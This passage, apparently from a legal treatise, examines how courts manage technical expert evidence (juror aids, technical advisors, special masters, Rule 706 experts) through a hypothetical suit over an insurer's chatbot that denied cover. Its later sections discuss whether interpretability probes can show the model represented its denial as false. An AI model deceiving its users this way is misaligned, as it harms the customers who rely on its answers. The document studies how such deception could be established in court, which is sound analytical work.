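Australian and English judges decide most civil cases without a jury, so American courts can learn little from their experience about how jurors would respond. A judge sitting alone can interrupt when an answer is unclear and return to it the next day, while jurors mostly have to listen. Jurors may also give weight to an expert's credentials and manner, and a face-to-face argument makes manner more noticeable.

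Federal judges may question witnesses, but doing so also becomes riskier, because jurors may read a sceptical question as a hint about who should win. In a free exchange, an expert may mention inadmissible material before a lawyer can object. If one expert testifies about the joint statement, jurors could treat a concession in it as settled fact even though the parties never accepted it. It is safer to give jurors only the points that both parties have formally agreed to.

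A judge can keep much of the benefit by holding the concurrent session without the jury, at the hearing on whether to admit the experts. If the judge admits both, they can testify to the jury one directly after the other, each answering lawyers' questions in the usual way. Hans reports that Shari Seidman Diamond recommends this order because it makes opposing experts easier to compare.

### Testing notes, questions, checklists and notebooks

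Hans and her colleagues also used their 60 Delaware juries to test whether practical aids help jurors with scientific evidence (Dann, Hans and Kaye, 2004, *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*).

The juries watched a video, about an hour long, of a bank robbery trial. Police had found two hairs in the hood of a sweatshirt, and their mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005), the experts agreed on the match but not on how many local men could have left the hairs. The prosecution's expert said 6, and the defence's expert said 57. Even a good joint statement could not have narrowed the dispute further.

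The researchers assigned ten juries to each of six conditions. Some jurors could take notes, and some could also submit written questions. Others received a seven-step checklist for working through the DNA evidence, or a notebook containing the experts' slides, a glossary, a witness list and the same checklist. Jurors answered eight factual questions about the DNA evidence, mostly true-or-false, before and after deliberating.

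| Aids available | Average score before deliberation (out of 8) | Average score after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All four | 5.60 | 6.14 |

No combination of aids did significantly better than having none. Even jurors with all four aids finished only 0.37 of a question ahead of jurors with none. The results are more favourable when the baseline is the jurors who could only take notes. After deliberation, jurors with the checklist (p = 0.022), the notebook (p = 0.005) or all four aids (p < 0.001) scored significantly higher than that group. But the notes-only group had the lowest average of the six groups, and its score had fallen during deliberation. Dann and colleagues point out that it did not differ significantly from the group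 without aids. This is a reason to be cautious about the favourable comparisons, because jurors with a helpful aid should also outscore jurors with none.

Jurors who said they had used the checklist or notebook also scored higher than other jurors, even after the researchers allowed for education. But jurors chose whether to use these aids, and the more attentive ones may have been more likely to do so. Hans's later summary, that jurors with some of these aids performed better, is therefore true of only some comparisons. Dann and colleagues conclude that the effect may be modest.

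The recordings suggest one reason. In the two conditions with a separate checklist, 86% of jurors said they had reviewed it, but jurors mentioned its questions only eight times in the deliberations of 20 juries. Two juries tried to work through it together, and both gave up about halfway. Apart from their own notes, jurors referred to the notebook's contents 17 times, mostly to look at the experts' slides.

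Only 22% of the jurors who could ask questions did so. Of those who explained why they hadn't, 77% saw no need and 8% said they didn't understand the material well enough. Jurors with more background in science and mathematics were more likely to ask, so the jurors who most need the procedure may benefit least from it. DNA specialists on call, not the experts in the video, answered the questions, and access to these specialists did not measurably raise scores either.

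A real trial lasts longer, which could make notes and notebooks more useful. The study also tested whether jurors remembered and understood facts, not whether they could tell which expert had the better-supported opinion. The researchers had made the other evidence ambiguous, so they could not score verdicts as right or wrong. Of the 60 juries, 26 acquitted, 20 convicted and 14 could not agree.

### Giving jurors something they can use

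The aids are easy to provide, so weak evidence may be enough to justify them. A judge in the insurer case could give each juror a notebook with the agreed points, a one-page glossary, both experts' slides and the short list of questions. The notebook should cover the agreed points briefly, because some mock jurors complained of too much technical detail on matters that nobody really disputed.

The DNA checklist let jurors reject both experts' calculations and stated that, if they did, neither expert's testimony would help them identify the robber. Jurors in the insurer case should likewise know that they can reject both opinions about a probe rather than choose the less bad one.

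Arizona's rules offer a workable procedure for juror questions. Jurors submit questions in writing, the lawyers can object out of the jury's hearing, and the judge may limit or refuse a question for good cause. A juror might ask whether the probe would also give a high score to a correct denial, which is the test the experts should have run. Jurors may wonder why the judge refused a question, so the judge should explain at the start that the rules of evidence exclude some questions.

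Written instructions on the law may matter as much as help with the science. The mock juries sent the judge 28 questions during deliberations, and in 21 they asked for further explanation of reasonable doubt. Jurors in the insurer case could be just as unsure about "more likely than not", so the judge should explain it in writing at both the start and the end of the trial.

The instructions should also warn against a mistake that several mock jurors made. The prosecution's expert said that the DNA excluded 99.98% of white men, and these jurors accepted the prosecutor's argument that this left only a 0.02% chance that the defendant was innocent. But if six local men could have left the hairs, and nothing else distinguished them, the chance that the hairs came from the defendant would be one in six. Jurors could misread a probe's accuracy in the same way, so the experts should agree on a table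 showing how many lies and how many honest mistakes the probe would flag under each side's assumptions.

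## Choosing a technical advisor, a special master or a court-appointed expert

Even after a good joint statement, the judge may be unable to follow the dispute, or the jury may have no way to choose between the experts. The judge can then appoint a neutral as a technical advisor, a special master or a court-appointed expert. These roles differ greatly in how much opportunity the parties have to respond to what the neutral says.

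| | Technical advisor | Special master | Court-appointed expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the power | The court's inherent power | Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53 | Federal Rule of Evidence 706 |
| Who hears the neutral | The judge, often in private | The parties, at meetings and hearings, and the judge, through reports | Both sides, the judge, and the jury if someone calls the expert to testify |
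| Gives evidence? | No | No, but may recommend findings to the judge on issues that no jury will decide | Yes |
| Can the parties question the neutral? | Only if the judge allows it | They can argue before the master and object to the master's rulings | Yes, before trial and in court |
| What the neutral may decide | Nothing | Whatever the appointment order covers, subject to the judge's review | Nothing |
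| Who pays | No rule says, but judges usually charge the parties | The parties, in shares the judge sets, or a fund the court controls | In most civil cases the parties, in shares the judge sets |

### Advice the parties may never hear

No federal rule provides for technical advisors. Judges appoint them under the court's inherent power, which is the authority a court needs to do its job even where no rule grants it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex parte Peterson* (1920). A coal company's receiver had sued for the price of goods, and the buyer claimed money back. The accounts contained so many disputed items that the trial judge appointed an auditor to go through them, without asking for the parties' consent.

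The auditor was to separate the disputed items from the undisputed ones and give an opinion on those in dispute, according to the summary in U.S. Reports. His report would be prima facie evidence, which a jury can accept if nobody rebuts it, and the parties could still call and question witnesses. The Court held that this did not violate the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in most federal civil suits. Reisinger (1998) explains in *Court-Appointed Expert Panels* that the auditor simplified the issues and left the final decision on the facts to the jury.

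Peterson's auditor worked in the open, but later courts used the same inherent power to let judges take advice in private. In the malpractice case *Reilly v. United States*, a judge sitting without a jury consulted an economist about damages without notifying the parties. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld this in 1988, reasoning that Rule 706's safeguards protect parties against an expert's evidence and that an advisor gives none. The court also set limits, quoted in Campbell's *Encouraging more effective use of court-appointed experts and technical advisors*. An advisor should act as a "sounding board" for the judge, and a judge should appoint one only as a "near-to-last resort", when the technical problems are unusually difficult.

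Advice can easily turn into evidence. The trial judge's opinion in *Reilly v. United States* lists five things an advisor may do: translate technical language, set out what the parties disagree about, relate the disagreement to the wider science, offer an opinion on the technical facts, and run experiments. In the insurer case, explaining what a linear probe is would only be translation, but an advisor who reruns the customer's probe and tells the judge that it failed has produced a new test result that neither side can check.

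According to the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Use of Technical Advisers by Board of Contract Appeals* (1981), agency boards that decide contract disputes may keep their advisers' reports private if the reports only analyse existing evidence. If a report adds facts or amounts to evidence itself, a court may require the board to disclose it. By that standard, the advisor's rerun of the probe should go to both sides.

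An advisor who only explains the technology can still harm one side if neither side hears the explanation. Suppose the advisor privately tells the judge that probes generally fail on chatbots that play a role. The judge then excludes the customer's expert, whose testimony was her only evidence about what the model represented. Her expert had trained the probe to separate falsehood from role-play, but she didn't know she needed to say so. An appeal might not help her, because appeals courts defer to trial judges on whether to admit expert testimony and would have no record of the remark.

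Reisinger describes a 1962 opinion in which Judge Carroll Hincks, dissenting in part, worried that a court might surprise the parties with its own expert or choose one with a hidden bias. Campbell notes that some courts have kept the parties out of the selection and refused them copies of the advisor's report. The appeals court in *Reilly* recommended that judges in later cases give the parties a chance to object by naming the advisor beforehand, put the advisor's instructions on the record, and have the advisor swear at the end to having followed them.

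The argument returned in *Association of Mexican-American Educators v. California* (2000), a class action over whether a skills test for California teachers discriminated against minority candidates. The trial judge had used a specialist in testing as his advisor. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the appointment, because it saw no sign that the judge had treated the advisor as a source of evidence. Judge Wallace Tashima disagreed on this point and proposed four precautions:

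1. Choose the advisor through a fair and open procedure, and deal with any objection about bias or qualifications.
2. Define the advisor's duties, preferably in a document that both sides receive.
3. Tell the advisor not to base advice on information from outside the case record.
4. Disclose the advice, through either a written report or a record of the private conversations.

Two years later, in *TechSearch v. Intel*, a patent suit about computer processors, the appeals court that hears patent cases upheld the use of an advisor and endorsed Tashima's list.

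The fourth precaution matters most, because an unbiased and well-instructed advisor can still be wrong, and only someone who knows what the advisor said can correct the mistake. The third precaution is hard to apply to a specialist in interpretability, who is useful to the judge because of having read the research and built probes before. A sensible reading would let the advisor explain general knowledge but forbid private investigation of the insurer's chatbot. In the breast-implant litigation of the 1990s, Judge Robert Jones went further than the list requires and let the parties raise questions about his advisors' reports before he ruled.

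### What a special master may and may not do

A special master can take over some of the judge's work, so Rule 53 is stricter about the appointment. Without the parties' consent, a judge can use a master for matters before or after trial only if no available judge can deal with them effectively and in time. A master can hold hearings and recommend findings at trial only on issues no jury will decide, and only if there is an "exceptional condition" or a need for an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages.

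The judge must give the parties a chance to object before making the appointment, and they can suggest candidates. The appointment order must state when the master may speak privately to the judge or to one side. If the parties object to a master's findings of fact, the judge normally decides those facts afresh.

The Supreme Court had already read "exceptional condition" narrowly in *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957). Judge Walter La Buy had sent two antitrust cases to a master for trial, explaining that they were complicated, would take weeks, and had come to him when his calendar was full. The Court held that none of these reasons was an exceptional condition. It thought complexity was, if anything, a reason to have an experienced judge try the case rather than a temporary substitute.

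The same objection defeated the best-known appointment of a master in a software case. In 1997 the Justice Department accused Microsoft of violating an earlier settlement by requiring computer manufacturers to take its web browser with Windows 95. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, on his own initiative, appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig to hear evidence and propose findings of fact and conclusions of law. Microsoft objected to the appointment and accused Lessig of bias.

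The appeals court in Washington cancelled Lessig's appointment in 1998, without relying on the accusation of bias. It accepted that masters can help enforce a settlement whose meaning is clear. But Lessig was to work out whether Microsoft had broken the settlement, which was the central question in the case, and Microsoft had not agreed to let anyone but a judge decide it. The technical difficulty of the subject did not justify giving that question to a master.

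A judge in the insurer case therefore could not ask a master to decide whether the chatbot represented its answer as false, still less whether the insurer knew. Supervising the experts' access to the model is a much safer assignment, and there is a detailed precedent. In two privacy suits against Google, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen let a special master run the search for relevant data. van Keulen (2021), in *Order Revising September 13, 2021 Scheduling Order*, set out three steps:

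- Google would list every database or log that might hold relevant information, with its purpose and how long Google kept the data.
- The master would meet both sides to choose which sources to search. Google would then explain the fields in each one and hand over the manuals for its search tools.
- The master would help the parties write the searches and would settle their disagreements.

The master could set deadlines and direct the parties without reporting to the judge at each step. This suits a dispute in which one side doesn't know what to ask for because only the other side knows what exists.

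Four years later, the same judge declined to appoint a master in an AI case, *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, in San Jose. Copyright owners wanted to examine the data Google had used to train its models, and complained that Google had delayed access by months and left out metadata they needed to identify their works. *No Special Master, But Judge Will Hear AI Metadata Discovery Issue* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that van Keulen would not take up the request for a master but agreed to hear the complaint about metadata. *Google's 'Failure To Communicate' In AI Fight Irks IP Judge* (Atkins, 2025) reports that after the hearing she again refused to appoint a master "for now" and criticised Google's lawyers for poor communication.

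The fullest account of van Keulen's reasons comes from Google (2025), a brief opposing the plaintiffs' later request for more time. Google had put 19 datasets, totaling about 1.5 petabytes, on a system that the plaintiffs' experts could search remotely, and the plaintiffs reported outages and unreadable files. Google quotes van Keulen as calling such trouble "not a bug" but a feature of handling so much data, and writes that she ordered only narrow, practical help. Google's engineers then met the plaintiffs' experts twice. Because Google was a party to the dispute and chose which of her remarks to quote, the brief may make her sound more sympathetic to Google than she was.

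Her two decisions are consistent if she based them on what the plaintiffs lacked. In the privacy suits, they needed to find out what data Google held. In San Jose, they had most of the data but were struggling to use it, and a few hours with the right engineer may solve that problem more cheaply than a master can. Chang, in a New York University law journal, is more favourable to masters and urges judges to appoint them in class actions over generative AI when opaque models and highly technical discovery hinder the litigation.

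Cost is a serious obstacle in a smaller case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright class action by authors, Judge William Alsup approved one special master at $500 an hour but later turned down another candidate, Theodore Cheng, whose rate of about $1,000 he thought too high, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup denies and criticizes Bartz book authors for changes* (2025). Alsup let the plaintiffs propose Cheng again with more detail, and Daily Journal's *Judge allows Anthropic author settlement to proceed after case reassignment* lists Cheng as the master who served during the settlement.

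At $500 an hour, 200 hours of a master's time would cost $100,000, compared with the $120,000 the customer in the insurer case spent on repairs. Forty hours would cost $20,000, which is easier to justify if she is also seeking punitive damages. Rule 53 requires the judge to consider whether the expense is fair to the parties. It also lets the judge charge more to the side whose conduct made the master necessary, so an insurer that obstructs access could pay most of the bill.

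### Asking an AI model in chambers

A judge can now get a technical explanation from an AI tool in seconds, for almost nothing, without appointing anyone. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites a survey in which 61.6% of the federal judges who responded in December 2025 had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. It also describes a case in which the majority and the dissent each cited ChatGPT's answers on whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge.

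Arbel and Hoffman generally favour using AI in contract disputes. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked experienced lawyers and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. The lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%. But Arbel and Hoffman object to a judge privately asking a model what the parties to a particular contract would have agreed, because they think this amounts to commissioning an expert report that neither side can cross-examine.

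They distinguish this from asking how people ordinarily use a word, which is like consulting a dictionary. Even then, they want the judge to disclose the question and how much the answer mattered. For questions about the case itself, the judge should tell the parties beforehand which model, version, prompt and settings the court will use, or give the task to a neutral expert. They do not recommend having a model draft the decision.

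The same distinction applies to a dispute about a probe. "What is an activation?" is a general question, and the hearing will probably expose a wrong answer. To answer "Does this probe measure falsehood or caution?", the model would have to decide the issue the experts dispute. Arbel and Hoffman's 88% figure doesn't show how well a model would do that, because predicting a missing contract term is a different task.

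An AI model has some advantages over a human advisor. The court can save every word of the exchange at no cost, which meets Tashima's fourth precaution. The court can also switch off web access so that the model can't look up the parties. Each side can put its own version of the question to the same model and show the judge any change in the answer.

Neutrality is harder to secure. The insurer's chatbot may be built on a model from the same company that supplies the judge's assistant, so the judge would be asking one of that company's products about another. The judge could consult several companies' models, but Arbel and Hoffman found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

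### Which role suits the insurer case

If the parties are fighting over access, the judge needs someone to manage the process, and a special master who has run large models is the natural choice. The master would first have the insurer identify and preserve the exact system that answered the customer. The master could then supervise both experts' tests on the insurer's machines and rule quickly when a program crashes or someone refuses a request. If an outside developer holds the weights, the master will have no more power over the developer than the judge has.

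Before appointing anyone, the judge should find out whether a magistrate judge is available. Rule 53 requires this check, and the parties don't pay for a magistrate judge's time. Ordering the insurer's engineers to meet the customer's expert may be enough without an appointment, as it may have been in San Jose.

A technical advisor suits a judge who has the evidence but cannot follow the argument over whether to admit it, provided the parties see the advice. The judge could give the advisor the experts' joint statement and ask in writing what a comparison with randomised copies can rule out, or why a probe might respond to caution. Both sides would receive the answers a week before the hearing and could correct them.

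The judge should not ask the advisor which expert is right. If the judge wants an opinion on that or needs someone to rerun the probe, appointing a Rule 706 expert for the hearing is fairer, because both sides can question that expert. Reisinger also prefers that neutrals assist at a hearing on admissibility rather than at trial, because the parties then keep control of what the jury hears. But if the judge admits both experts, the jury will face the same conflict without the neutral's help.

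When the jury must decide whether the probe's score reflected falsehood or caution, only a court-appointed expert, of the three, can help jurors directly. Jurors never hear from a technical advisor. Since 2003, Rule 53 has barred a master from making findings on a jury issue unless the parties consent, so a judge who wanted a report like the one in *Peterson* would now normally appoint an expert under Rule 706.

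If the judge expects to need a neutral opinion at trial, it is better to keep one qualified specialist out of the advisor and master roles, even though using one person for everything might be more efficient when few people are qualified and each needs time to learn the system. An advisor who has spent months talking privately with the judge would make a poor witness. The insurer's lawyer could not cross-examine the advisor fully without asking about those conversations, and the judge would be presiding over an attack on someone whose advice had already shaped the rulings. A master who has ruled against the insurer on access would be open to a similar complaint.

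## Appointing an expert under Rule 706 and presenting the findings to a jury

A specialist who has neither advised the judge privately nor ruled on the parties' disputes can testify as a court-appointed expert. Rule 706 describes the procedure briefly and leaves most choices to the judge. Few judges have used it, and a common worry is that jurors will accept whatever the appointed expert tells them.

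### Proposing and choosing the expert

Under Rule 706, either party can ask for a neutral expert, or the judge can propose one. The judge may order the parties to show cause why there should be no appointment, which gives them a chance to object, and may ask them to nominate candidates. The judge can appoint someone both sides accept or someone neither side proposed, but the expert must agree to serve.

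Judges nearly always propose the appointment. For a Federal Judicial Center study, *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging (1993) interviewed judges who had used Rule 706. Of the 61 who identified who first suggested the appointment, 54 said they had suggested it themselves. A party with a strong case has a reason to ask for a neutral expert, who would probably confirm it, but few lawyers want to help appoint a witness they can't control.

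The judges often chose experts informally. In 41 of 66 appointments the judge picked the expert without suggestions from the parties, and in 29 of those the judge relied on personal or professional contacts. A few judges asked friends to serve. Cecil and Willging found no sign that this had harmed anyone, but a losing party would have good reason to distrust an expert chosen that way.

Judge William Alsup used a more open procedure in *Oracle v. Google*, a suit over Google's use of Oracle's Java software in Android phones. Oracle's economist estimated the damages at between $1.4 billion and $6.1 billion, while Google argued that it owed nothing, or at most about $100 million. Alsup (2011) recounts in *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc.* that he invited objections and then told the parties to agree on two candidates. They agreed only after he dropped a requirement that the candidates come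 from the local district. He held a conference with the lawyers and both candidates, then appointed the economist James Kearl. He also appointed a lawyer, John Cooper, who represented Kearl for free, worked with both sides on the order describing Kearl's duties, and dealt with disputes about Kearl's bills.

Timing can decide whether an appointment works. Sidak (2013), in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, describes how Richard Posner, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, nominated him in two patent cases. In *Apple v. Motorola*, Posner nominated him more than thirteen months after the suit began. Apple objected three days later, because Sidak had taken public positions on a disputed issue and had written articles with one of Motorola's experts. Posner thought Sidak would be unbiased but withdrew the nomination. He then threatened to question the lawyers and their experts in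 court if they couldn't agree on somebody else. They agreed, but the new expert never filed a report, because Posner excluded both sides' evidence on damages and dismissed the case.

In *Brandeis University v. East Side Ovens*, Posner nominated Sidak early. Nobody objected, and Sidak submitted a 120-page report in time for the hearing on the parties' experts. Sidak concludes that judges should choose a neutral expert before the parties know what they want the expert to say. He earns his living as an expert and favours wider use of the rule, but Cecil and Willging's interviews support him on this point. Most of the judges who had appointed an expert just before or during a trial said an earlier appointment would have helped. Only one late appointment was in a jury trial, where the judge can't easily pause the trial for a month while the expert works.

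The judge in the insurer case could therefore choose the neutral at an early pretrial conference and have them start work once the experts' joint statement shows what remains in dispute.

### Duties, findings and payment

The judge must tell the expert what to do, either in writing, with a copy on the court's file, or at a conference the parties can attend. In the Brandeis case, Posner instructed Sidak in ten short paragraphs to analyse the damages and, if asked, advise whether the parties' experts had done responsible research. Sidak could confer with those experts, with the lawyers present if the parties wished. Posner would discuss only administrative details with him unless the lawyers were present.

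Other judges have been less strict. More than half of those who answered Cecil and Willging's question had communicated with their expert without the parties present, although about half limited these conversations to practical matters such as availability. A judge who wants private technical advice should appoint a technical advisor instead.

The court-appointed expert must give any findings to both parties. Each party can then depose the expert, and the judge or either party can call the expert to testify. Both parties can cross-examine the expert, including the one that called the expert. The parties also keep their own experts, who can answer the court-appointed expert's criticisms.

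Three of the judges in the study asked for a preliminary report and let the expert revise it after reading the parties' reports. That would work well in the insurer case. The neutral would examine the chatbot before either side had suggested what the results meant, and comparing the two versions of her report would show where the parties' experts had changed her mind.

Judges also screen a neutral's testimony for reliability. Posner first told Sidak that the parties could not challenge the reliability of Sidak's work before trial, then amended the instruction to let them. Alsup excluded some of Kearl's opinions in 2012, according to Fish & Richardson's *Oracle v. Google*. *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc* (Alsup, 2016) describes further exclusions, including any testimony that relied on a statistical model whose underlying data no expert in the case could test. The insurer could raise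 the same objection to a neutral who used a probe trained on another company's confidential data.

In most civil cases, the judge sets the expert's fee, divides it between the parties and decides when they pay. The fee then counts as a cost of the case, which the loser normally pays. The parties should pay in instalments as the work proceeds, because a neutral who had to wait for the loser to pay would have a reason to hope that the insurer lost, since the customer might not have the money.

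The fee depends on the assignment. In *Monolithic Power Systems, Inc. v. O2 Micro International Ltd*, a patent suit about power circuits for laptop screens, the court-appointed engineer, Enrico Santi, had 35 days to review the material and prepare a report. He spent more than 75 hours on the analysis, not counting the time he spent writing the report, according to the appeals court's opinion (Rader, 2009). At $500 an hour, 75 hours would cost $37,500. Sidak had a team of economists working full-time for about a month, which would surely cost far more than the $120,000 the customer spent on repairs. The judge could cap the neutral's hours and order the insurer to advance the whole fee. Appeals courts have allowed such orders, but many judges told Cecil and Willging that they would not make one side pay the whole fee just because the other was poor.

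### Why judges seldom appoint anyone

Cecil and Willging sent a questionnaire to all 537 active federal district judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 of them, or 20%, had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and 45 of the 86 had done so just once. The researchers estimated that the group had made about 225 appointments in total, though a search of published opinions had found only 47 cases in which a judge made an appointment or discussed one at length.

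Of the judges who gave an opinion, 87% thought court-appointed experts could be helpful in at least some kinds of case. Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, and many gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a suitable neutral | 14 |
| Difficulty arranging payment | 14 |
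| Recognising the need too late | 13 |
| Unfamiliarity with the procedure | 11 |

Sixty-three of the 81 judges had appointed an expert, so the table mostly reflects the views of judges willing to do it. Among the 18 who had not, 13 mentioned respect for the adversarial system, compared with 26 of the 63. Explaining the procedure to judges or offering them lists of candidates might do little to persuade those who have never used the rule, because most of them think that finding and testing evidence is the lawyers' job.

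Newer figures are incomplete. CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses* reports that Cecil later thought appointments were still rare but increasing somewhat. Sidak looked for cases in which courts had appointed neutral economists and, apart from Posner's patent cases and a large antitrust settlement, found only five publicly reported as of March 2013. Published cases undercounted appointments in the earlier survey, and they probably still do.

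Counting appointments also misses cases in which parties changed their behaviour because the court might appoint a neutral. The committee that drafted the rule expected this possibility to have a "sobering effect" on party experts. About a third of the judges who had appointed one expert told Cecil and Willging that they had also used the threat of an appointment to encourage settlement. One said that parties whose experts completely disagreed generally re-evaluated their cases once he pointed out the risks. In the insurer case, an expert who planned to testify that probes never work might moderate that claim if a neutral specialist was likely to examine it.

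Appeals courts rarely interfere when a judge appoints an expert, but they haven't encouraged the practice. In *Monolithic*, Rader upheld Santi's appointment but wrote that the practice troubled the court "to some extent". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Circuit Allows But Discourages Court-Appointed Experts* predicts that this remark will limit appointments in cases that could be appealed to the same court.

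### How much weight jurors give a neutral

Rule 706's drafting committee acknowledged the complaint that a court-appointed expert acquires an undeserved "aura of infallibility". One judge who shared this concern told Cecil and Willging, "To appoint an expert is to decide the case."

Their results seem to bear this out. They asked whether the disputed issue was resolved consistently with the expert's advice or testimony. In 51 of 58 responses the answer was yes, including all seven jury trials. Only two outcomes were inconsistent, and judges had decided both. Of the other five experts, two had only explained the technology, and three had supplied information that the judge combined with other evidence.

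But a jury can agree with a neutral without deferring to her. Suppose a neutral is right 90% of the time, and a jury that never hears from her is right 75% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right in 67.5% of cases and both wrong in 2.5%, so they will agree 70% of the time. One judge who regularly appointed medical experts in asbestos cases reported that juries had agreed with them in 13 of 16 cases, or 81%. With only 16 cases, the difference between 81% and 70% could easily be due to chance.

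Judges also tend to appoint experts when the parties' evidence is missing or evenly balanced. As Cecil and Willging point out, a new witness is likely to be decisive in such a case, whether or not being appointed by the court gives that witness extra authority.

In *Monolithic*, the jury departed from the neutral expert's opinions. Before trial, Judge Claudia Wilken had called the idea that jurors would understand the patent "foolishness" and suggested that the court's expert would come close to deciding the case. At trial, she told the jurors that Santi, the court's expert, was an independent witness, but that this alone was no reason to give his opinion more weight. Santi thought that only claim 12 of the disputed patent claims was obvious, meaning too small an advance on earlier inventions to deserve a patent, but the jury found all of the disputed claims obvious. He also thought that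 Monolithic's products infringed only claim 12, because he considered them equivalent to the patented circuit, but the jury found that they infringed claim 14 as well.

The jury went further than Santi in Monolithic's favour on the first issue and in O2 Micro's favour on the second, so it neither simply copied him nor consistently favoured one side. The parties' own evidence still mattered. Monolithic's expert testified that an earlier patent already contained one of the disputed features, and O2 Micro neither cross-examined him on this nor had its own expert address it. But Santi's testimony had largely supported Monolithic, which won, and we can't tell from one verdict how much his testimony contributed to that.

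Experiments can separate the effect of the court's appointment from the effect of the testimony. In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts* (1991), Brekke, Enko and colleagues showed 686 registered voters a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial, and 540 of them then deliberated as jurors. The eight versions of the trial varied whether the expert evidence concerned a polygraph test or rape trauma syndrome, whether it was one-sided or balanced, and whether it came from a court-appointed expert or the parties' experts. According to Cecil and Willging, jurors gave the court-appointed expert no more weight than an expert called by a party.

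*Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert* (Cooper and Hall, 2000) used a civil case about a car accident injury. Hall's research suggested that a court-appointed expert did not automatically influence jurors more than the parties' experts did, though the influence could still be strong in some circumstances. In related work on medical liability, jurors' decisions depended partly on whether the defendant was an individual or a corporation. Jurors might therefore resist a court-appointed expert who sided with an insurer more than one who sided with the insurer's customer.

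These experiments make it less likely that jurors find an expert more credible just because the court appointed her. They provide less evidence about the effect of a neutral expert who breaks a tie. If jurors give equal weight to the opposing testimony of the customer's expert and the insurer's expert, a third specialist who agrees with one of them leaves the other outnumbered, even if jurors think her no more credible than the other two.

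Such influence is welcome if the neutral is right, but a single neutral may hold an unusual view. Suppose again that specialists rate the likelihood that the chatbot represented its answer as false at 40 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. About one in four specialists picked at random would give a rating above 50. A jury that followed one of them would find for the customer on this point, even though the average specialist thinks the claim is less likely than not. If the judge appointed three specialists, which the rule allows, and the jury followed their average, the risk would fall to about one in eight.

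### Telling the jury who made the appointment

Rule 706 lets the judge decide whether jurors learn that the court appointed the expert. Jurors learned this in six of the seven jury trials that Cecil and Willging examined. In one trial, the side that benefited called the expert "with great flourish", had the appointment order read aloud and asked several questions about the expert's neutrality. Two experienced judges said they would stop lawyers from mentioning the appointment.

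It is hard to hide from jurors that the court appointed an expert. Willging (1986), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, asks who would call the witness if neither party wanted to. If the customer's lawyer called the neutral expert without explanation, jurors would naturally assume that the customer was paying her and discount her testimony for a false reason. Who chose and paid an expert is relevant to credibility, so it seems better to tell jurors the truth and limit what they infer from it.

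The judge in the insurer case could explain that the court appointed the neutral because the subject is difficult, that both sides are contributing to her fee, and that she may be wrong. As in *Monolithic*, the judge would tell jurors to examine the basis for her opinion as they would any other witness's, though nobody knows how well such a warning works. The explanation should come from the judge, in words both sides have seen, so that neither lawyer can turn it into an endorsement.

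It would also help if the neutral testified soon after the two party experts, while jurors remember the dispute, and if each party expert could then reply. Without those replies, the neutral would have the last word on evidence that jurors cannot check themselves.

It can also be difficult to cross-examine a neutral about bias. Kearl had testified for Samsung, which makes Android phones, in a separate suit against Apple. Oracle asked Alsup to remove him, arguing that if it questioned Kearl about bias towards Google, jurors might conclude that the court had endorsed Google's side by appointing him. Alsup (2015), in *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc*, found that Kearl's work for Samsung had not concerned Android and kept him, but promised to address any such inference in an instruction to the jury. The instruction was never needed, because the jury found in 2016 that Google's use of the software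 was fair and so never considered damages.

A neutral who has testified once may also become unacceptable to the side her testimony hurt. According to the Northern District of California's *Monolithic Power Systems, Inc. v. O2Micro International Limited*, O2 Micro opposed Santi's appointment in a later case against Monolithic, citing his earlier role and his contacts with Monolithic's agents. Interpretability is a small field, so a few lawsuits could leave many of the suitable experts open to similar objections.

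### Asking a question the neutral can answer

The judge controls the neutral's influence mainly through the question. Suppose the order in the insurer case asks: "Did the model lie?"

The word "lie" has no agreed technical meaning, particularly for a model playing a role, and to a juror it implies an intention to deceive. In *Pennwalt v. Durand-Wayland*, a patent case that Cecil and Willging describe, a court-appointed expert testified that parts of two machines were "functionally equivalent". The patent owner argued that this settled the legal question of equivalence, but the court disagreed because the expert had used the phrase as an engineer and had not applied the legal test. A neutral who said that the chatbot "lied" would invite the same confusion, and jurors might treat her answer as proof that the insurer committed fraud.

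The question also combines two findings, that the model had the information and that it used it, and the first can be true without the second. Two neutrals might agree that there is an 80% chance that the model's activations contained the information that its answer was false, and that, if they did, there is a 60% chance that the model used this information when it denied cover. One might say that the model lied, because the information was probably there. The other might say that it did not, because the chance that the information was both there and used is only 48%. The jury would think that the neutrals disagreed about the science, when they disagreed only about the meaning of "lied".

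A better order would read:

1. Examine the version of the chatbot that answered the plaintiff, with the instructions and policy documents it had at the time.
2. When it denied cover, did its activations contain information that the denial was false? Explain how far your tests rule out other causes of the result, including caution, obedience to instructions and text copied from the policy.
3. If the information was present, what evidence is there that the model did or did not use it in producing the denial?
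4. How often would your method give the same result for an honest mistake, and how do you know?
5. Identify any point on which competent specialists would disagree with you. If the available methods cannot answer a question, say so.
6. Do not give an opinion on whether the model "lied", whether the insurer knew anything, or which party should win.

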